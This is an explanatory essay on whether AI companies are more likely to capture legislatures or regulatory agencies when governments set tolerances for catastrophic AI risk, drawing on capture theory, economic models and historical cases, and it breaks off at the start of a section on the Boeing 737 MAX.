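# Industry capture of legislatures and agencies over AI risk

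## What industry capture means and how a level of AI risk gets set

Industry capture, which most scholars call regulatory capture, occurs when a regulated industry's own efforts cause a lasting shift in public decisions away from the public interest and towards the industry's. The idea grew out of studies of American railway, broadcasting and trucking regulation. It is now part of debates over artificial intelligence because governments have to decide how much risk of catastrophe from the most capable AI models is acceptable. A decision-maker's risk tolerance is the level of risk it accepts in exchange for the benefits of an activity. AI companies earn money by releasing their models, and a higher risk tolerance usually means fewer delays and lower costs for them.

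There are not many of these companies. The frontier AI firms, meaning the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* put the number that fell under that state's 2025 law at roughly five to eight. They do not agree on how governments should treat them. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared the policy statements of five firms and found a wide spread:

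- Anthropic asks for a new agency that could test models and block a release posing a significant risk of catastrophic harm.
- Microsoft, in a statement from 2023, favours licences for models and for the data centres that train them.
- OpenAI would build up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, but does not address whether it could halt a release.
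- Google proposes an industry-funded body under government supervision, to which developers would certify their own models.
- Meta rejects review before release, arguing that even a month's delay could cost the United States its lead.

AI companies are split over specific bills. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported a dispute over a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. AI money also backs rival funds in elections. Anyone who claims that "the industry" captured a legislature or agency therefore needs to say which company they mean.

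### What a legislature and an agency each do

A legislature passes statutes that determine whether a rule will exist, whom it covers, which body will run it and with what powers and budget. An agency works within that statute. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) explains that the US Congress has long delegated much of the detail to agencies, which turn broad statutes into specific binding rules. They generally do so through notice and comment, in which the agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone may send written comments, and the agency must consider them before it issues the final version. The agency then applies the rule by inspecting, testing and choosing whom to pursue.

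Outsiders influence legislatures and agencies in different ways. Their influence on legislation is most visible in lobbying, where firms and interest groups spend heavily for access. They lobby agencies over rules too, but the public can also submit formal comments, which most federal agencies post online.

### Four places where a risk tolerance can sit

Some industries have an explicit limit on the risk they may impose. In British nuclear regulation, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Under most AI rules so far, the tolerated level of risk has instead depended on a combination of the statute's wording, a numerical threshold, a test protocol and the decision whether to enforce.

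The level of risk a statute allows depends partly on its wording. A legislature can forbid "unreasonable risk", a phrase that New York's legislators put into their AI safety bill and later dropped. California's SB 53 covers a "foreseeable and material risk" of catastrophe (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026 would let the government block a model only when the risk is foreseeable and imminent (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). A model that might help someone build a biological weapon within two years poses a material risk but probably not an imminent one, so the government probably couldn't block it under the federal draft. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a bipartisan House bill, refers to "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation"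 but leaves open what is acceptable.

California's SB 53 sets its scope with numerical thresholds. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the law, a single incident of certain kinds counts as a catastrophe if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or if it does over $1 billion of damage to property. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes. These numbers determine which companies and disasters count, but unlike the British nuclear limits, none of them is a probability. A 1 in 100 chance of an accident that kills 51 people meets the same thresholds as a 1 in 100,000 chance of that accident, and only the word "material" in SB 53 distinguishes the two.

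Whoever writes the test protocol chooses what to test for, how hard to look for it, and which result counts as a failure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes two common practices that give developers a lot of discretion. Developers use capability thresholds (what a model can do) as a stand-in for risk. Many also judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline, and they choose different baselines. Under SB 53, a large developer defines its own capability thresholds, assesses its own models against them, and publishes the method. California's Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations on who and what the law should cover, but the Legislature doesn't have to follow them. Anthropic's draft would add outside evaluators. The developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI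 objected that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

**The decision whether to enforce.** Under the same draft, the Commerce Department would have to make its case in federal court before it could block a model, and no other agency or official could suspend one. A different system could let an agency block a release itself and leave the company to sue. Even if both systems defined a dangerous model the same way, under the draft the model would stay on the market while the government argued its case. Capacity matters as much as legal power, because an agency with too few testers can't fully apply a strict standard. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a proposed framework in which CAISI must evaluate models before release but cannot stop them, and in which developers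 may go ahead if CAISI misses a deadline.

Legislatures write a standard's wording and usually set its numbers. Agencies more often control the protocol and the enforcement, though a statute can limit their discretion over both. A company that wants a looser standard can therefore try to weaken any of these four parts, and it needs to succeed with only one.

### The test for capture

The usual evidence for capture is that a company got what it wanted. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, consider this far too weak. In their definition, regulation is captured when it is repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone alleging capture has to

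1. offer an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could show to be wrong,
2. show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry, and
3. show that the industry acted on purpose, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

They set the standard of proof that high because a lower one had produced bad history. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone, since it would come round to the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted his letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it shows only that one lawyer made a prediction. Another supposedly classic case is the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to widen the broadcast band, which suited existing broadcasters. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter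 of the same book, report that there is no trace of improper pressure from the broadcasters, and that listeners and manufacturers had wanted the same decision.

Much writing on AI falls short of this test, sometimes by its own admission. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, coded 100 news articles and counted 249 instances of capture mechanisms, a result they call an emergency. They also state that the study does not quantify how far capture occurs. A count of mechanisms helps show whether companies are trying to influence policy, but little about whether they changed any decision. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 policy experts in early 2024. Most did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured, though many disliked how much influence companies had. These interviews took place before SB 53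 and the federal bills of 2026, so they are a weak guide to present opinion. They are more useful for showing how hard the public-interest step is. The experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation, including innovation and competitiveness as well as preventing harm, which came up in 15 of the 17 interviews.

One way around the problem is to let the law define the public interest. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggested measuring capture as a departure from the intent of statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This works well for an agency but is nearly useless for a legislature, because the legislature writes the statutes used as the standard. Carpenter and Moss accept that legislative capture exists, but they think deregulation by elected lawmakers is less likely to meet their definition, because voters have repeatedly had the chance to object. Comparing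 legislatures and agencies by the statutory standard will therefore locate most of the capture in agencies, regardless of what companies have done. A fair comparison needs a measure that applies to both, such as expected benefit and harm.

### A hypothetical example

Suppose a rule requires a frontier AI firm to meet a safety standard before it releases a model. In this invented example, loosening the standard is worth $200 million to the firm and costs the public $600 million in expected harm. Expected harm is probability times damage, so an extra 1 in 100 chance of a $60 billion disaster would produce the $600 million. Society as a whole loses $400 million.

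How bad this is depends on what the rule was worth before. Carpenter and Moss separate weak capture, where the public still gains from having the regulation, from strong capture, where it would do better to scrap or replace it. Their closing chapter puts this in a formula. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, C the loss due to capture, and η the minimum net benefit that justifies having a rule. Capture is strong when

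B − K − C < η

and weak when C is too small to push the total below η. In the example, loosening cuts B by $600 million and K by $200 million, so C is $400 million. Take η as zero. If the original rule had a net benefit of $1 billion, $600 million of it survives and the capture is weak. If the original net benefit was only $300 million, the loosened rule does $100 million of net harm and the capture is strong. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare, which matters because critics often treat any sign of capture as a reason to abolish the regulation.

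The example is what they call corrosive capture, in which firms weaken regulation. In the older theory, which the economist George Stigler made famous in 1971, firms acquire regulation to keep competitors out. People who argue publicly about AI often assume this older kind of capture, with big developers welcoming licences that small ones cannot afford. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried more about weak rules or no rules at all.

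The $600 million is also the least certain number in the example. If the firm persuades officials that the extra chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, their estimate of the expected harm drops to $60 million, and loosening the standard looks like a gain of $140 million. If the firm is right, everyone benefits, and this is ordinary influence that regulators need. If the firm is wrong and knows it, and the looser standard lasts, this is capture. Outsiders may be unable to tell the two apart for years, particularly when the firm holds most of the data.

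Causes other than capture could produce the same loosened standard. A short-staffed agency might let a deadline pass because it lacks competence or money, which isn't capture unless the firm had lobbied for the deadline or against the agency's budget. A president might order the agency to be lenient so that the country stays ahead of China. That is presidential control, and it becomes capture only if firms can be shown to have brought about the order. Moss and Carpenter cite research on mine safety in which political appointees measurably changed enforcement beyond the industry's influence. They also cite a study of the Minerals Management Service, the offshore oil regulator that critics called a rubber stamp after the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010. The agency favoured industry partly because of voters and legislators who had given it conflicting aims.

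### The channels

The table lists the main ways a firm can influence officials. The last column gives the conventional view, which the evidence may or may not support.

| Channel | How it works | Venue people usually expect it to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Campaign donations and election spending | Legislatures |
| Information | Draft bills, technical data, comments, framing of the problem | Both, and agencies most on technical detail |
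| Careers | The prospect of a later job in the industry (the revolving door) | Agencies, and also legislators and their staff |
| Status | Officials come to share the outlook of people they admire or mix with | Agencies |
| Threats to leave or litigate | Moving investment elsewhere, or suing over a rule | Legislatures for leaving, agencies for litigation |

Two of these channels have their own names. Information capture means gaining control of a decision through the volume and technicality of what a firm submits. Cultural capture works through status. No money changes hands, and the official may not notice it has happened. Carpenter and Moss require the same proof of cultural capture as of the other kinds, including proof that firms set out to shape the climate of opinion for their own benefit, which is a demanding standard for a shift in prevailing opinion.

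When Wei and colleagues asked which channels mattered in AI policy, agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews and direct advocacy in 13. The most common answers were ways of supplying information, which is the channel industry can use most easily with both legislatures and agencies. Campaign donations were not among them.

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that large technology firms can capture legislatures and agencies alike, because the gains from weakening a rule go to a few companies while the costs are spread over everyone. In the example, the firm could spend almost $200 million on getting the standard loosened and still come out ahead. Divided among some 340 million Americans, the $600 million comes to less than two dollars each, and few people will write to a senator or comment on a proposed rule over that amount. This gives the firm a strong motive, but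 under Carpenter and Moss's test, a motive doesn't prove capture without evidence of how the firm acted on it.

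## The case that legislatures are easier to capture

Some lawyers and economists think an industry can capture a legislature more easily than an agency, because legislators need votes and campaign money and don't have to justify their decisions. The economic part of this argument comes from a theory that people usually cite to show that industries capture agencies.

### A theory about elected politicians

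Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argued that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them, and that it mainly benefits them. ProMarket (2021) traces "capture theory" to this paper. In Stigler's account, however, the industry buys its regulation from a political party with "the two things a party needs: votes and resources". The resources include campaign contributions, help with fund-raising and jobs for party workers. He also guessed that legislative leaders collect much of their reward outside politics, and that this is why so many politicians are lawyers. Every company employs lawyers, so it can send business to a congressman's law firm, whereas it would have to bribe a congressman who was a doctor.

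Legislators sell favours to industries because refusing could lose them their seats. A legislator who turned down ten large industries would face ten efforts to elect someone more helpful. The voters who gained from the refusals wouldn't provide enough support to make up for this, since each favour would have harmed any one of them very little.

Agencies have a smaller part in the theory. Economists often denounced the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring the railroads, and Stigler thought this made as much sense as denouncing a grocery chain for selling groceries. To get a different commission, he wrote, reformers would have to change its political support and stop rewarding commissioners for their services to the carriers. Readers understandably took this as a theory about agencies, since several of his examples are agency decisions. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for instance, had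 not allowed any new trunk airlines since 1938.

His statistical evidence is about state rules. In the early 1930s railroads were losing freight to trucks, and every state limited how much a truck could weigh. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds for trucks serving one railroad station but only 7,000 for trucks serving two or more, which competed with trains. Across 48 states, the limits on four-wheel trucks were looser where farms had more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer (so trucks were less of a threat to railroads) and where the roads were better. These factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits. A second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave weak results, with more than half of the coefficients not statistically significant. Both tests compare rules with interests but include no evidence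 of what anyone did to get the rules, so they fall short of Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture.

Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, turned Stigler's argument into mathematics and changed its conclusion. He calls his decision-maker a regulator but gives that person a politician's goal, which is to win the largest possible majority. He defends this by assuming that voters judge elected politicians partly by how their appointees perform. Let M be the majority, p the price consumers pay, π the industry's profit and c its production costs. The politician's problem is to

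maximise M(p, π) subject to π = f(p, c)

M falls when the price rises and grows when profit rises. At the politician's best choice,

M_π = −M_p / f_p

M_π is the support the politician gains from one more dollar of industry profit. For a small price cut, −M_p is the support gained and f_p is the profit the industry loses, both per dollar of price. The politician adjusts the price until an extra dollar of profit brings as much support as a price cut that costs the industry a dollar.

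Suppose that an industry's profit is 10p − p², which peaks at 25 when the price is 5. Each unit of profit brings the politician one unit of support, and raising the price by one loses four units of support from consumers. The politician will set the price at 3, which leaves the industry a profit of 21. If consumers reacted twice as strongly, the price would fall to 1. It would reach 5 only if consumers did not react. Peltzman concluded that an industry will almost never get everything it wants from politics, because some of the losers will object.

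Peltzman didn't apply the model to catastrophic risk, but it gives a worrying result if the price is replaced with a risk tolerance. Shoppers notice prices, but hardly anyone can notice that the yearly chance of an AI disaster has risen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If voters don't react to the change, the politician has no electoral reason to give the firm less than it wants.

### What a contribution can buy

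Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, put a price on the exchange. Their subject was trade policy. Each organised industry tells the government how much it would contribute under each possible policy, and the politicians then choose the policy that is best for themselves. They care about contributions and also about the welfare of voters, so they maximise

C + aW

where C is total contributions, W is voters' total welfare measured in dollars, and a is the weight a politician puts on a dollar of public welfare compared with a dollar of contributions.

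In the earlier hypothetical example, loosening a safety standard was worth $200 million to a frontier AI firm and cost the public $600 million in expected harm. The firm would pay at most $200 million. It can therefore buy the change only if

200 > a × 600

which means that a must be below one third. The politician has to value a public dollar at less than a third of a contribution dollar. This version counts only the losses of people outside the firm. Grossman and Helpman count all voters, and the firm's owners are voters too. On their definition W falls by $400 million, and the firm can succeed with any politician whose a is below one half.

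The firm would need to spend far less than $200 million, because it only has to make up for what the politician loses by harming the public. If a is 1/100, a little over $6 million is enough in the first version of the calculation. A small contribution can therefore buy a very costly favour, and the less a politician cares about the public, the cheaper the favour becomes. How low a is in real legislatures has to be measured.

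Organised opponents would change the result. If the people who bear a third of the loss could act together, they would pay up to $200 million to keep the standard, and the firm could not outbid them. Rival AI companies might oppose the firm on some bills, as might safety groups with rich donors. The general public probably won't, because each person stands to lose less than two dollars.

Firms can't influence agency officials with campaign contributions, but they may be able to offer something else, such as a later job. Stigler, Peltzman, and Grossman and Helpman didn't set out to compare legislatures with agencies, and their models would apply to any official who had something to gain from the industry. The claim that legislatures are easier to capture also requires evidence that agencies are harder to influence.

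### Reasons, records and review

That part of the argument comes from two American law professors. Jerry Mashaw defended giving agencies broad powers in an article subtitled "Why Administrators Should Make Political Decisions" (Mashaw (1985), in *Prodelegation*). Steven Croley examined who benefits from the procedures that agencies must follow (Croley (2000), in *Public Interested Regulation*).

Congress has very few such procedures to follow. It can legislate on anything within its constitutional powers without explaining itself or offering evidence, as Legal Planet's *The Misleading Argument Against Delegation* (2016) points out. A member can introduce a bill on the floor and Congress can pass it with no public participation. Courts can review whether the law is constitutional, but they generally won't strike it down because legislators reasoned badly.

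An agency that wants to change a rule by notice and comment has to do much more than a legislature does. Croley points out that it must disclose the important information behind its proposal and keep the comments in a public record. It must also publish an explanation with the final rule, answering the arguments it received. If someone sues, the agency must defend the rule, and a court may reject the rule if the agency ignored relevant evidence.

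In Congress, the firm in the example might need only a sentence in the middle of a long bill. At an agency, someone would have to explain in writing why an extra 1 in 100 chance of a $60 billion disaster is acceptable. A university lab could then submit a calculation showing that the expected harm is three times the benefit, which would be risky for the agency to ignore. Croley argues that this makes money less useful. Submitting the same comment again adds almost nothing, whereas a second campaign contribution is worth as much as the first. He thinks congressional committees respond more to the number of letters and the amount of campaign support.

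Committees also make it easy to block a bill. In the US Congress, a committee chair can usually kill a bill by never scheduling a vote on it. A firm that wants no rule at all may therefore need to win over only one or two people, who don't have to explain why the bill died.

Three political economists, Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, offer a well-known reply to Croley. They argue that Congress imposed these procedures to control agencies, because public notice of a proposed rule gives legislators and their favoured constituents time to stop it. Croley answers that the notice also helps journalists, watchdogs and public-interest lawyers, who would otherwise find agencies much harder to follow than industry does. Even if McCubbins and his colleagues are right, their argument does little to show that legislatures are harder to capture, because a Congress that controls its agencies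 passes on to them whatever influence industry has over Congress.

Some experimental evidence supports requiring reasons for decisions. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, describes experiments from Edward Stiglitz's book *The Reasoning State* in which having to give reasons improved people's decisions, especially when they knew that somebody would review the reasons. The duty also exists outside the United States. Mashaw quotes a European Union charter that obliges the administration to give reasons for its decisions.

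Croley also offers cases in which agencies acted against powerful industries, including the Environmental Protection Agency's standards for ozone and fine particles and the Food and Drug Administration's attempt to regulate tobacco. The tobacco industry defeated the FDA's attempt in court in 2000, when the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the agency that power.

He admits two large gaps in his argument. Officials may talk privately with companies before publishing a proposal, and very often do, so a firm can help shape a rule before the public hears of it. The procedures also do little to make an agency act. An agency must explain itself when it loosens a written standard, but usually not when it never writes the standard or doesn't enforce it. This second gap matters a great deal for frontier AI, since most of the rules a firm might dislike don't exist yet.

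Croley concludes that when procedural rules don't determine an agency's decision, it depends on what officials want. He expects people who choose public service to believe in their agency's mission. *Temporary Accidents?*, a review of his later book on the subject, found his argument that agencies are independent convincing, but his argument that they use this independence to serve the public less so. That seems fair, because rules that keep Congress and lobbyists at a distance protect officials whether or not they serve the public.

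### The derivatives law of 2000

People who distrust legislatures can cite the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000, which dealt with derivatives. These are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults. By the late 1990s banks were trading them privately in enormous amounts. In May 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a paper on whether these private contracts needed more regulation, but it proposed no rules. The Treasury Secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission publicly objected the same day. That autumn Congress barred the CFTC from making new rules on the subject for several months, and Born left in 1999.

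In December 2000 Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which removed most private derivatives between large, sophisticated parties from the CFTC's authority and also restricted the SEC. Phil Gramm, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, had held up an earlier version because he wanted tighter limits on the SEC. Congressional leaders attached the final text to a year-end spending package, which the Senate passed without a recorded vote. If the CFTC had given up the same powers by rulemaking, it would have had to take comments and explain why Born's questions no longer mattered.

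Eight years later the insurer AIG nearly collapsed, largely because of derivatives it had sold as protection against defaults, and the government committed about $180 billion to rescue it. Congress gave regulators authority over most of these contracts in 2010.

Financial firms lobbied hard for the Act, and Congress ended an agency's inquiry with very little explanation. Whether the lobbying caused this is harder to establish, because so many senior officials already agreed with the industry. The House had passed an earlier version by 377 votes to 4. In 1999 a working group of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC, by then led by Born's successor, had recommended exempting many of the same contracts. Many of these officials seem to have sincerely believed that large traders could look after themselves. Their agreement with the industry also weakens the case that agencies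 resist it better than legislatures do.

### Whether voters can punish legislators

The main objection to this case is that voters can vote out a legislator but not an agency official. The law professor David Schoenbrod has made this objection for years, most directly against Mashaw, in *Delegation and Democracy* (1999). He argues that Congress delegates to avoid blame. Legislators pass a statute promising clean air, leave an agency to decide who must pay for it, and then offer to help constituents on both sides who complain about the agency.

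Schoenbrod contrasts two parts of the Clean Air Act of 1970. Most of the Act set goals and left the rules to the Environmental Protection Agency, and it passed almost unanimously. One section set a rule itself, requiring carmakers to cut three pollutants by 90 percent, and it was among the few parts that legislators fought over. Schoenbrod wants more of these fights. If a bill says that a factory may emit X pounds of sulphur, someone can propose Y pounds instead, every legislator has to vote, and the local newspaper can report the vote. A vote that drives 5 percent of a district's voters to the challenger changes the margin by ten points, enough to unseat many legislators. He thinks agencies are worse for unorganised people, who lack the lawyers and experts needed to take part in rulemaking. He also blames delegation to agencies for years of delay in removing lead from petrol.

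This is a serious argument about how Congress ought to work but a much weaker defence of how it does work, and some of the best evidence against it is Schoenbrod's own. In 1996 Congress gave itself a fast procedure for voting down new agency rules. Over the next eighteen months agencies issued thousands of rules, and legislators criticised many of them, but the Senate voted on only one and the House on none. Schoenbrod observes that legislators have many ways to keep a controversial bill from reaching a vote. If they can avoid the votes that would make them accountable, voters' power to remove them does little to prevent capture.

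Mashaw doubts that recorded votes would help much. A legislator votes on a whole bill, mostly worded by others, and few voters would understand the text if they read it. He thinks voters do better to judge a candidate's general outlook, such as pro-business or pro-labour. Schoenbrod replies that voters don't need to read the bill, because they learn what they need from the public fight over it. That is plausible for a rule that closes a local factory, but less so for a change to an AI testing standard whose expected harm to each voter is less than two dollars. Coglianese, writing about Stigler's theory, notes that voters have little incentive to learn about policy proposals, and that this limits their ability to punish politicians who champion harmful ones.

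Voters have some influence over agencies, since the president appoints their heads. Mashaw thinks this can make agencies more responsive than a legislature tied to detailed statutes. Schoenbrod answers that nobody picks a president over one regulation, which is true, but it is also true of most votes for Congress. Staszewski goes further in *Reason-Giving and Accountability*, arguing that voters don't really hold elected officials to account for specific decisions. He would instead require public officials to give reasons that people who disagree with one another could accept.

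Elections are an especially poor check on rare disasters. A legislator who helps loosen an AI safety standard can expect several elections to pass before anything goes wrong, if it ever does, and may collect contributions throughout. Gramm left the Senate in 2002, six years before AIG's rescue. An agency official who loosens a standard may also have retired before a disaster happens, but if the change went through notice and comment, people could have challenged the agency's reasons in court as soon as it issued the rule.

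## The case that agencies are easier to capture

Many political scientists and economists think an industry can capture an agency more easily than a legislature. Legislators take up a subject for a few months and move on, whereas an agency deals with the same companies year after year. It depends on them for much of its information, and few outsiders follow its work closely enough to notice a small concession.

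### Ageing agencies and their clients

Marver Bernstein, a political scientist at Princeton, gave this view its best-known form in a 1955 book on American regulatory commissions. He thought they went through a life cycle. Reformers campaign for years until the legislature creates a commission. The young commission is zealous but inexperienced, and the industry has better lawyers. The public assumes the problem is solved and loses interest, leaving the commission with few allies. In middle age it avoids conflict, and by old age it is the industry's partner and protector.

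The evidence for this was thin. Six years later Bernstein, in *The Regulatory Process*, observed that the idea that industries capture their regulators had gained acceptance partly through repetition, and that scholars had published few in-depth studies of it. Weingast (1978) compared the theory with the budgets Congress gave several agencies. His tentative results showed that groups other than producers influenced the budgets in a way that ruled out the life cycle.

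A company can want to avoid a disaster and still accept a higher chance of one than the public would, because it keeps the profits from moving quickly and bears only part of the damage. Bernstein also suggested that safety agencies might be different, because no firm wants to build an unsafe reactor or sell an unsafe vaccine, but that is only partly right. In 1955 Cutter Laboratories, under a federal licence, sold polio vaccine containing live virus, which paralysed about 200 people and killed 10.

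The political scientist James Q. Wilson offered an explanation that doesn't depend on an agency's age. In a passage quoted by the Technology Liberation Front (2010), he defined client politics as politics in which one small interest gets most of a programme's benefits and a large number of people bear the costs. He contrasted it with entrepreneurial politics, in which an industry bears the costs and the public benefits. Passing a strict AI safety standard is entrepreneurial politics, so somebody has to rouse the public to get it through. Loosening the standard afterwards, as the firm in the earlier hypothetical wants to do, is client politics.

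A legislature may vote on a standard once, while an agency applies it to every new model, so most opportunities for client politics come after the vote. But legislatures also grant many favours to small interests. Wilson's idea of client politics implies that agencies are easier to capture only if the public watches them less than it watches legislatures.

### What it takes to keep an official honest

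*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole 1988; journal version 1991) presents a mathematical model of how a legislature could stop a firm from buying an agency's silence. In the model, Congress sets the terms for both the firm and the agency that supervises it.

1. The firm knows whether its technology is cheap or expensive to run, but Congress doesn't. Congress reimburses the firm's costs, so a firm with cheap technology can pretend that it is expensive, put in less effort and keep the difference.
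2. The agency investigates. It may find proof of what the technology really costs, or it may find nothing.
3. The agency reports to Congress. It can't forge proof, but it can hide what it has found and say the search failed.
4. If the agency has proof that the technology is cheap, the firm will lose its extra profit once Congress hears about it. The firm is therefore willing to pay for silence.

To prevent this, Congress has to make disclosure worth more to the agency than silence:

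(1 + λ)(s₁ − s₀) ≥ Φ

Here s₁ is the agency's income if it discloses the damaging proof, s₀ is its income if it reports nothing, and Φ is what the firm gains from silence. The term λ measures waste. Giving an official something worth $1 costs the firm $(1 + λ), because bribes are risky and favours are often worth less to the official than they cost the firm.

Suppose that a government tester finds a dangerous capability in an AI model, and that the firm gains $200 million if the finding stays hidden. The firm can't simply hand over a large share of that. It would most likely pay the tester through a lucrative job later on, and at most half of one percent of the gain might reach the tester that way. Then 1 + λ is 200, and the tester's other incentives to disclose the finding must be worth at least $1 million to outweigh the job. Promotion, professional reputation or the fear of prosecution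 could provide part of this, but few governments would pay a tester a $1 million bonus. If the firm needs five testers to keep quiet, however, they have to share the $1 million, and a reward of slightly more than $200,000 would be enough to get at least one of them to disclose the finding.

*A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) also considers forbidding the agency's experts from joining the firm afterwards. The firm then can't reward them with a job, so the government doesn't have to outbid it.

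In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress can also reduce what the firm gains from the agency's silence by weakening the firm's incentive to cut costs. This makes it less profitable for the firm to pretend its costs are high, but it also makes production less efficient. Nobody in the model pays a bribe, because Congress ensures that none would work, but the threat of bribery still costs the public money. An AI law could similarly delay every model above a certain size by a fixed period, whatever the testers find. Firms would gain less from a hidden test result, but the law would delay safe models too.

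In Grossman and Helpman's model of campaign contributions, organised opponents could outbid the firm. In Laffont and Tirole's model, an interest group can buy only silence from the agency, so a group that wants the truth to come out has nothing to buy. Some of the firm's opponents may also want silence. People who live near a polluting plant, for example, benefit if Congress stays ignorant, because it then orders less production. Pressure from the two groups can therefore add up rather than cancel out.

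Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress wants what is best for society, an assumption they call an oversimplification. Their model explains how an agency could fail a well-meaning legislature, but it can't show that agencies are easier to capture than real legislatures. They also suggest that the "agency" could stand for both an agency and the congressional committee that oversees it, in which case some of the captured officials would be legislators.

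Rewards for disclosure can backfire too. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a system in which governments license private inspectors to check AI companies. If the government pays inspectors only when they catch unsafe behaviour, good inspectors will deter that behaviour and earn nothing, so they have little reason to invest in better tests. Bova and his colleagues recommend paying inspectors unless they miss something they should have found.

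### Influence without payment

An industry may be able to capture an agency without offering its officials anything. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, explains how this "information capture" works. An agency has to consider every comment it receives, but nothing requires the senders to be brief. Companies can keep sending letters, technical memoranda and petitions, and keep holding meetings, for as long as the agency is working on a rule. Public-interest groups with small staffs can't keep up with it all, so they drop out, and the agency hears mostly from industry. Wagner argues that this works even on officials who are determined to resist.

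This is a problem for Croley's defence of the public record. If a university lab submitted a short calculation against loosening the standard, the firm could answer with 2,000 pages of test results that only it could reproduce. The agency would have to deal with them, whereas a legislator could leave them unread. Wagner adds that the same thing can happen when no company is trying to manipulate the agency. That wouldn't meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which requires intent, but the public would be no better off than if the manipulation were deliberate.

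Nolan McCarty, another Princeton political scientist, thinks the difficulty of the subject favours industry. In his model, *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), a legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm, and the agency can learn about the subject only by watching how the firm regulates itself. The more complex the subject, the closer the outcome is to what the firm wants. Appointing tougher staff to the agency doesn't fully solve this, because a firm that disagrees with the agency invests less in regulating itself, for fear that the agency will use the results against it. An AI company might similarly run fewer safety tests if it expected a regulator to act on them.

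An agency could escape this dependence by hiring its own experts, but the best-qualified people often work in the industry, which can pay them several times a government salary. McCarty's earlier chapter, *Complexity, capacity, and capture* (2013), discusses the same difficulty in finance, where reformers after the 2008 crisis mostly chose to strengthen the regulators rather than restructure the industry.

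*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) examines how bank regulators came to share the banks' outlook. In one example, a Californian named Barbara Smiley sued Citibank in 1992 over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervised Citibank, proposed a rule that counted late fees as interest. Under the rule, Citibank's fees had to comply only with the law of South Dakota, where its credit card business was based. Twenty-five states supported Smiley, but the Supreme Court deferred to the agency and Citibank won. In 2003 the same agency proposed to override state laws more broadly. It received more than 2,700 comment letters, and apart from form letters the vast majority opposed the plan, but the agency refused to change the main point. Notice and comment didn't stop the agency from siding with the banks, and in Smiley's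 case neither did the courts. Judges might be less deferential today, since the Supreme Court ended this kind of deference in 2024.

Kwak suggests that regulators are more likely to accept the views of people they identify with, people of higher status and people they know socially. He relies partly on experiments. In one, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than others, although the army had assigned the platoons at random. In another, participants offered more money to people whom the researchers had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were effectively random. Neither experiment tested whether status changes a regulator's decision about a bank. Kwak also describes a visit that staff of a new consumer protection agency made to a large bank in 2010. An employee of the bank's regulator said "No, I'm one of you" to a bank executive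 who had mistaken the employee for a member of the visiting team.

Kwak accepts that cultural capture will usually be impossible to prove. In a later blog post, *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he concedes that regulatory decisions always have too many possible causes. His theory also predicts that some agencies will resist industry. The Environmental Protection Agency tends to attract people who care about the environment, while before 2010 few people became bank regulators to protect consumers. It is hard to say which an AI agency would resemble. Many people who worry about AI disasters have worked at the companies that build the models, so the same recruits could have both a strong commitment to safety and friends in the industry.

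### The Boeing 737 MAX

People who distrust agencies often cite the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified Boeing's 737 MAX airliner in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a single faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly.

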